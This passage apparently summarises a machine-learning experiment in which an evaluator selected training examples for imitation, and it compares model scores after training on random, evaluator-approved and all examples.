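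The team then used an evaluator to choose examples for another model to imitate. The model scored 11.4 before training, 21.6 after training on 9,139 randomly chosen examples, and 23.5 after training on the same number approved by the evaluator. Training on all 19,050 examples, good and bad, raised its score to 24.8, so using the evaluator saved computing time but did not produce the best model. The team did not update the evaluator as the model improved, so their proposal that the two should develop together remains untested on the longest tasks.
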